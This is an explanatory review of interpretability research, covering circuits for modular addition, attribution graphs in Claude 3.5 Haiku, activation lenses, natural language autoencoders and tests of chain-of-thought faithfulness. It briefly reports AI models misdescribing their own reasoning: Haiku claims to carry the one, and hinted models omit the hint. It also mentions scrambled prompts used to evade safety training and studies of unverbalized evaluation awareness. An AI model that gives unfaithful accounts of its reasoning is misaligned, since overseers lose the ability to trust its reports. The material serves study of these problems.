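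The distance from the centre affects how much higher the right answer scores than the others. The Pizza method multiplies the Clock's score by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which is 0.97 for 1 + 2 but 0.26 for 10 + 5. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 it is zero, so every answer gets the same score and the right one can't be identified. Zhong and colleagues found that their network compensated by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each isolated circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

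Both networks add correctly, so someone who had studied only the first could predict the second one's answers but be wrong about which sums are harder for it. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that did not use circles.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. This abstract description explains what the networks have in common, but we still need the more detailed descriptions that distinguish Clock from Pizza to explain why 1 + 7 is difficult for one of them.

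Modular multiplication seemed for some time to have no such neat solution, because networks trained on it appeared to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to how researchers had analyzed the networks. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$, 6 is $3^3$ and 5 is $3^5$. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives $3^5$, or 5. This matches the ordinary product, 12, which is 5 modulo 7. With the numbers arranged by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding exponents. So when researchers fail to find simple steps in a network, they may be analyzing it in the wrong terms.

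### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

People can be unsure how much to rely on an explanation even when it fits most of a network's activity. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Someone who doesn't understand the network can prove such a bound only by running it on every input, but understanding it should allow shortcuts.

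"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the model then outputs the number that received the most weight in total. Each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number 1 smaller. If the input is 22, 22, 22, 23, the 23 gets 3.4 / (3 + 3.4), or about 53 per cent of the weight, which is more than the three 22s combined.

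The team wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof strategy | Calculations (approx.) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all numbers well below the largest alike | 2 million | 70.2% |

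Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The attention weights, for instance, depend almost entirely on the size of the numbers, but small irregularities remain. In the real model these largely cancel out, but the proof must cover the case where they all push towards a wrong answer. When the team simplified several tables of weights separately, the combined worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

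Proofs of the same length also gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. The method can therefore test an explanation's faithfulness without relying on whether it sounds right. But a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. Although the explanation above is good, the shortest of the three proofs guarantees an accuracy almost 30 points below the model's real accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, it will be very hard to write short proofs about a model with dozens of layers. They suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst ones.

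Small networks can be hard to understand even when no proof is required. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for researchers who hope to understand models fully. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC knows about the work on modular addition, but it has a stricter standard for full understanding and thinks the field is not close to meeting it for these models. It argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones.

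### Tracing one answer in a commercial model

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for recovering the steps behind an answer in very large models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that led a model to one token of its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

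1. **Train a replacement for the MLPs.** The replacement is a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream at each layer and predicts what the MLPs will add, using a small number of features that people can try to name. A feature at one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on each token.
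2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The predictions are imperfect, so the researchers run the prompt through Haiku and add an *error node* wherever the replacement differs from the real MLP. They also freeze attention, which means that they copy Haiku's attention weights for this prompt instead of explaining them. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on the prompt.
3. **Draw the connections.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's value times a fixed weight. If a "Texas" feature has the value 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 3 to that feature's input (the numbers are invented).
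4. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can give millions of connections. The researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.
5. **Group the features.** They name the remaining features and put those with similar roles together by hand, because no automatic grouping worked well enough.
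6. **Test the graph on Haiku itself.** They change the values of a group of features in the real model, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the corrected copy matches Haiku's output by construction. It could still arrive there by different steps.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done this by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

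In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital city. Together, these two groups activate features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside these steps, so both guesses were partly right.

They then tested the steps separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku continue with something that wasn't a capital. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and inserted the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

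If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the intervention method holds the model's activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

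Arora and colleagues repeated the case in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons' values. This shows that the intermediate step can be found without training a transcoder, but it doesn't confirm the details of Haiku's graph, because Llama is a different model.

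### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The model trained on modular addition used a single method, but Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel paths in Haiku for the ordinary sum 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 and another near 60, and activate a feature for sums near 92. In another path, which uses only the last digits, a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" activates features for answers that end in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer. When asked for its method, however, Haiku describes carrying the one.

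The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs such entries because no feature can detect a sum in a single step. A feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second, so

$$\text{input}(1,4) + \text{input}(2,3) = \text{input}(1,3) + \text{input}(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature meant to detect sums of 5 is active whenever its input is above zero, and each digit adds a fixed amount to that input depending on its position. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits appear in the same positions. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the feature must also wrongly respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The same problem prevents a single unit from computing exclusive-or. The network can avoid this problem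 by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then combining the results.

Interventions mostly confirmed the separate paths. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph could be used to predict that the last digit would change, but not what it would become.

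Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sums. In one list of academic references, Haiku must predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. The explanation of one prompt correctly predicted the effect of a change in a very different one.

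Addition is also unusually easy to check, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first misnamed some of these features after reading examples of ordinary text. For instance, they thought the feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5". Researchers have no comparable complete set of inputs for checking features about refusing harmful requests.

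### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. On a good graph, a trained person can often spot the main steps within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours, not counting the tests that follow. But each graph explains only one token, so studying every token of a 300-token answer at that rate would take 300 to 600 hours, and most of the graphs would probably be unclear.

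Error nodes show where the replacement failed, but not what Haiku was doing there. They affect later features, and the graph doesn't show what caused them. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software with some of its words scrambled, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful. People trying to get round a model's safety training often write prompts like this, so the method can fail on the inputs that matter most to safety researchers.

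Frozen attention causes a different gap. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and was given three options, of which (B), 1945, was correct. The graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of features active on option B, but it doesn't show the more interesting part, which is why those features were active there and not on the other options. A graph also leaves out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. When Haiku invents an answer, a researcher may need to know what kept the "unable to answer" features inactive.

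Finally, the corrected copy can respond to interventions differently from the real model. One layer after a change, their responses have a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences build up over later layers. The published interventions are also fairly coarse, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These interventions are good evidence that a step like "Texas" exists and matters, but weaker evidence for the exact connections in the diagram.

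### Progress on attention and automation

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes, lists a July 2025 method that explains attention in terms of interacting features and adds these explanations to attribution graphs. The method addresses the gap in the multiple-choice example, but it probably makes the graphs larger. How much one position attends to another depends on pairs of features, one from each position. If each position has about 235 active features, there are more than 55,000 pairs to consider for a single attention head.

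The method that Arora and colleagues published in 2026 reduces the work involved. It works directly on neurons, so it needs no transcoder and leaves no error nodes. It scores every neuron with one backward pass, while the older method they compared it with used ten. It also gave similar results on verb agreement without matched pairs of singular and plural sentences, which is useful because people often can't write a matching pair for a behaviour they don't yet understand.

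The method still freezes attention when it calculates the scores, so it leaves the multiple-choice problem unsolved. Someone also has to decide what a group of neurons means, though AI agents like those Tigges and colleagues used can do some of this.

### The limits of searching for circuits

Even better, faster software may not be able to find every circuit. The 512 neurons of the modular-addition network can form $2^{512}$ different sets, a number with 155 digits, so no computer can test them all. In 2024, Federico Adolfi and colleagues used complexity theory to study whether a cleverer search could avoid most of this work in networks made only of MLPs. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable. For example, on standard assumptions, any method that always finds the smallest circuit sufficient for a behaviour will take impossibly long on some large networks. In many of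 these versions, accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easier.

The proofs apply to methods that must work on every possible network. A method without such a guarantee may do well on the networks that training produces, which could be more regular than the worst cases. For example, ranking neurons by score was enough to find about 200 that control verb agreement in Llama. Testing a proposed circuit on a fixed set of sentences also takes only a few runs per sentence. But nobody knows whether those 200 neurons are the smallest set that controls agreement, or how many other sets would pass the same tests.

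### The four abilities in small and large models

| Ability | Modular-addition network | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new cases | The formula gives scores for all 12,769 sums | Some steps recur in other prompts, but a graph covers only one |
| Say what would change the output | Removing any of the five frequencies does serious damage | Swapping Texas for California gives "Sacramento", but changes to digits are harder to predict |
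| Name the mechanism | Yes, including the roles of most neurons | Main steps only, usually without the reasons for attention |
| Know where the explanation stops holding | Anyone can check every input | Error nodes mark gaps in a traced prompt, but not in others |

The formula for the small network predicts better than the network itself. When Nanda and colleagues used it to calculate the scores, the loss on test sums was about a fifth of the original network's. A person could use the formula to work out any of those sums with a pocket calculator, without the weights. Nobody can do anything similar with a graph of Haiku, because the graph starts from an answer the model has already given.

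The gap is smaller for predicting changes to the output, since the researchers correctly predicted the effect of replacing Texas with California in a model much larger than the one that adds modulo 113.

It is much harder to know whether an explanation of how Haiku completed one prompt applies to others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a feature for saying "during" that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, so someone who had traced one prompt could not assume that Haiku used the same features to produce the word in another.

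## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

An attribution graph can take a trained person hours to read. The work would go faster if software could turn an activation into English, and researchers have built several tools to try this. Their output ranges from a yes-or-no answer about one property to several paragraphs of free text.

### Probes

To train a probe that detects Spanish, a researcher runs a few thousand texts through a model, labels each one as Spanish or not, and stores the activation $h$ from one layer at the last position. A linear probe then computes

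$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is near 1 for Spanish texts and near 0 for the rest. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts that played no part in training. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

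According to Barez and colleagues, researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to catalogue many of the things activations contain, from grammatical categories to sentence length. But a model may not use everything its activations contain. In the loan network, income changes nobody's score. Suppose this is because two hidden units both hold the applicant's income in thousands, such as 30 for someone who earns 30,000, and the output unit multiplies one by 1 and the other by −1, so the two cancel out. A probe could still read every applicant's income from those units with perfect accuracy.

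A probe may also succeed by memorising labels. *Control tasks*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how easily it can do so. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose a probe gets 97 per cent of real grammatical labels right and 95 per cent of random ones. Its success with the real labels is then weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

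To find out whether the model uses what a probe has found, researchers can combine the probe with an intervention, for example by removing whatever part of the activation lies along the probe's direction. With $w$ scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

For the two income units, $w$ is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the activation $(30, 30)$ becomes $(0, 0)$. The probe can no longer recover the income, but the applicant's score does not change. A change in the score would have been evidence that the model used the income, although Makelov and colleagues showed that interventions along a single direction can mislead.

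The bigger practical drawback is that a probe can detect only what its labels cover. Someone who doesn't know what to look for needs a tool that can describe a model's internal states without predefined labels.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A language model already has a way of turning activations into words, the table $W_U$ that it applies after the last layer. The *logit lens* applies the same table early, to the activation from a middle layer:

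$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on these methods, tries to translate the internal states of a 34-layer Gemma model into words, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to connect webs to spiders, which the prompt doesn't mention. At the lower layers the tutorial examines, the top words are words like "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

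The method assumes that every layer stores a concept in the same direction as the final layer does. This is roughly true in late layers and less true in earlier ones. An alternative, the *tuned lens*, learns a correction for each layer by training it to match the model's final output. Because of this training, the corrected readout tends to skip ahead to the answer, showing "eight" to someone hoping to see the intermediate step "spider".

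### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents a different correction. It calculates how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the residual stream after the last layer. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the result is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, called a *Jacobian*. Each entry gives the rate at which one number at the end changes with one number at the earlier layer.

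The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because it depends partly on what a particular text does with a concept. To isolate the general link between activations and words, Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts resembling the text on which models first train. They also average over positions $t$ in each prompt and over every position $t'$ from there onwards, since a concept may affect a word that comes much later:

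$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \text{ over all prompts and all pairs with } t' \ge t$$

Here $h_L$ is the residual stream after the last layer. The result is one table per layer, which the researchers compute once and then apply to any activation:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

A stream of only two numbers is enough to show what the table does. Suppose that after the last layer the first number stands for "been" and the second for "spider", but that a middle layer stores "spider" in the first number. The activation there is $(1, 0)$, and the logit lens reads it as "been". Now suppose that raising the first number by 1 at the middle layer raises the second by 0.8 at the end, on average, and that nothing else has any effect. Then

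$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

which reads as "spider".

The output is a row of words for each layer and position, with the highest-scoring word first. On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" overtake it at layer 25. The words in a row are those that activations like the one at that layer and position tend, across many texts, to make the model write, now or later. The row is easily misread as a prediction of the next word or a statement about what the model is doing.

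The mathematics gives some reason to expect the Jacobian lens to work. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the averaged Jacobian differs from the best possible linear readout to the extent that the model's later layers are not linear and its activations are not normally distributed. The gain over the logit lens can be modest. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for facts that a small model represented but did not state. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens found them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. In the early layers, each lens found a few that the other missed, which looks like noise.

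Using the lens takes little compute, with one extra multiplication per layer. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

A row containing "spider" is convincing partly because the reader already knows the answer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether the concept affects the model's answer. Each word has its own direction at each layer, so they could measure how far an activation extends along "spider" and "ant", swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When they did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

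They repeated the test on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap could also have changed the answer without changing any reasoning, if the "spider" direction happened to contain a little of "8". In that case, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth in the model as swapping "8" for "6". The animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept of the animal before it has computed the number.

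The swaps were less reliable when the same concept was used to answer many different questions. Replacing France with China correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had barely appeared in the lens's output. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other form.

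Another experiment shows that a word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal states. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often for both tasks, so a person reading the lens output could not have told which task depended on it.

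The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its lines in about the right place, so it must keep some track of their length. Yet no numbers appear in the lens while it does this, and swapping the model's internal representations of numbers has no effect. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

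### How much of an activation the lens covers

At a typical position, about 25 of the lens's directions are active at once. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10 per cent of the model's information, because variance does not measure how much the activations matter.

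Gurnee and colleagues combined probes with swaps to find out how much what the lens cannot express matters. For an unspoken concept such as China, they averaged the activations from prompts that imply it in different ways and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split the resulting direction into a part the lens could express, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder.

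| What they swapped, on 90 two-step questions | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 60% |
| The part of the probe that the lens can express | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens values held fixed | 6% |

The model's answers to questions like these depend mostly on the small part that the lens can express. The last row suggests that the remainder affects the answers mainly by bringing the concept back into that small part at a later layer. But the researchers chose questions that require a nameable intermediate step. Removing the lens's most active directions ruined the model's performance on such questions but left much of its ordinary text prediction intact, so the method misses a great deal of what the model does.

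### What the lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of the lens. It has one direction per token, so it can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A row with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the rows are mostly noise, either because nothing there is ready to become a word or because the averaged table works poorly so far from the output. Some rows in the middle layers make no sense either.

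Anthropic asked Nanda to review the work publicly. He found the swaps compelling evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and he considers the lens a rough way to read it. He mainly distinguishes learning which variables a model stores from learning how it computes them. The lens is almost entirely a tool for the first. It can show that "spider" came before "eight" but not how the model got from one to the other, which attribution graphs are meant to show. He also expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there, so he recommends using it more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them.

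Nanda and two students rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or verse, the lens gave single Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". An English vocabulary might have hidden this. Suppressing the tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The result is preliminary, but it shows how much the lens's output depends on which words are tokens.

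One reader replied to the review with a small preregistered test of whether a ready-made lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect when the model had silently followed a hint in its prompt. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that weighted the words in the text scored 0.690, and the difference fell short of the margin the reader had set. On control prompts without a hint, the lens scored 0.591. The reader treated this as chance and as evidence against Nanda's worry about false positives, but the reported range of 0.532 to 0.659 is entirely above 0.5, so the result doesn't fully support that conclusion.

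Results also depend on which words a person looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens at the start of a reply to predict whether a model would produce a certain marker. On the same scale, the median score across four sets of prompts was 0.531 with Anthropic's word list and 0.717 with an extended list.

### From an activation to a paragraph and back

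A list of single words can't express "the user's first language is probably Russian". Anthropic published a method in May 2026 that can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of the same language model:

- The *target* is the model under study, and its weights do not change.
- The *verbalizer* receives one of the target's activations in place of a token in its prompt, and writes a description of it.
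- The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor together make up a *natural language autoencoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that English text takes the place of the list of features. Training tries to make the average squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat{h}$ as small as possible. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

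$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs this average, regardless of the text, scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Training from scratch doesn't work, because a verbalizer that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write down what a language model would probably be processing at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. At this stage the autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer then wrote its own descriptions, and further training made it more likely to write descriptions that led to better reconstructions. This raised the scores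 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### A perfect score with false descriptions

This training doesn't reward a description for being true. In the earlier example of superposition, dogs were at $(1, 0)$ and cars at $(-0.5, 0.87)$. Suppose the verbalizer writes "cars" for the dog activation and "dogs" for the car activation, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "cars" into $(1, 0)$ and "dogs" into $(-0.5, 0.87)$. Both activations are then reconstructed perfectly from wrong descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it falsely.

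Private codes of this kind don't seem to be the main problem in practice. Both models start out using English normally, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. If the descriptions had relied on a code that depended on exact wording, the reconstructions would have got much worse. This is a weaker test for my example of swapped labels, because "cars" translated into French would still be wrong in the same way.

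A verbalizer can also score well by repeating the text. An activation depends heavily on the words just before it, so quoting those words gives the reconstructor much of what it needs. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text but no description scored 0.64, while the autoencoder they compared it with scored about 0.8. Without that baseline, a reader might take a score of 0.64 as proof of considerable insight into the model.

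Some descriptions do contain information that isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, even though the verbalizers had been trained on the original models, not these copies. The verbalizers couldn't have simply quoted the word from the text, though they might sometimes have guessed it from the hints.

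The best evidence that descriptions can be more than labels comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference between those activations to the model. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6.

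### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false claims that anyone can check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary, gives an example from the rabbit couplet. The description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In another case, the description wrongly claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle.

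Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The reconstructions improved during training, while the share of false claims stayed roughly the same. The researchers advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

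That advice rests on claims about the input text, which a reader can check against the text itself. Claims such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked this way, though they are the ones people most want from the method. They are presumably wrong at least as often. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues for judging each claim separately, since one paragraph can mix true and invented statements and still give a good reconstruction.

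Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce invented claims by having a second model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. Doing it only briefly at the end made claims more accurate with little downside. They also found that after the first 100 of 500 training steps, descriptions became less informative about how Qwen had solved a maths problem and about the period of a book it was reading, even as the reconstruction score kept rising.

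Their study also gives some reason for encouragement. Qwen guessed an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the descriptions revealed information it could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the essay and guessed far better than Qwen did either way.

Computation also limits the method. Describing a single activation takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

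### What a person can do with the readouts

| Ability | Probe | Jacobian lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict new cases | Predicts the labelled property, not the output | Often shows a middle step before the answer | Suggests themes that need checking |
| Say what would change the output | Only with an added intervention | Swaps succeed in 40 to 70 per cent of trials on the larger models | Edits changed a rhyme about half the time |
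| Name the mechanism | No | Names stored concepts, not how they combine | Rarely states a cause |
| Know where the explanation stops holding | Held-out texts and control tasks give some idea | A blank or strange row has several possible causes | False claims read like true ones |

The entries for changing the output describe results researchers got by altering activations, but most people can alter only the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readouts help people do that. One case used a short program with a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

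Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict their results. The model was given the conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would make a large difference. In some runs it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and the same was true for two other predictor models. The study did not include the Jacobian lens.

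The readouts did change some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. They usually mentioned both the thing the edit would alter and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, better descriptions won't help much, and testing whether the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake means renaming them and running the model again.

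## Does a model's own account of its reasoning show how it reached an answer?

Someone who sees Gemma get a program's output wrong could ask it why it answered "2 to 9" instead of examining the readouts. Gemma would reply in fluent English, but its explanation may be plausible without being faithful to how it reached the answer.

Language models give three kinds of account of themselves:

- **A chain of thought.** The model writes this before the answer, so it can be part of how the model gets there.
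- **An explanation requested afterwards.** This can't have influenced the answer, which already exists. Haiku's claim that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59 was an explanation of this kind.
- **A report on an internal state**, such as "I am thinking about bread". Researchers can test this by changing the activations and asking again.

### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test of a chain of thought in 2023. They added something to a prompt that pushed the model towards a particular answer, such as worked examples whose right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the cause. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a recent version of the test, which uses multiple-choice questions:

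1. Ask the model a question with four options and record its answer and reasoning. Suppose it picks B.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random, say C, and ask again with a hint added. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C. If the model still picks B, or moves to D, the hint did not have its intended effect.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

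The result is the share of changed answers that come with an acknowledgement:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hint, with reasoning that acknowledges it}}{\text{all answers that moved to the hint}}$$

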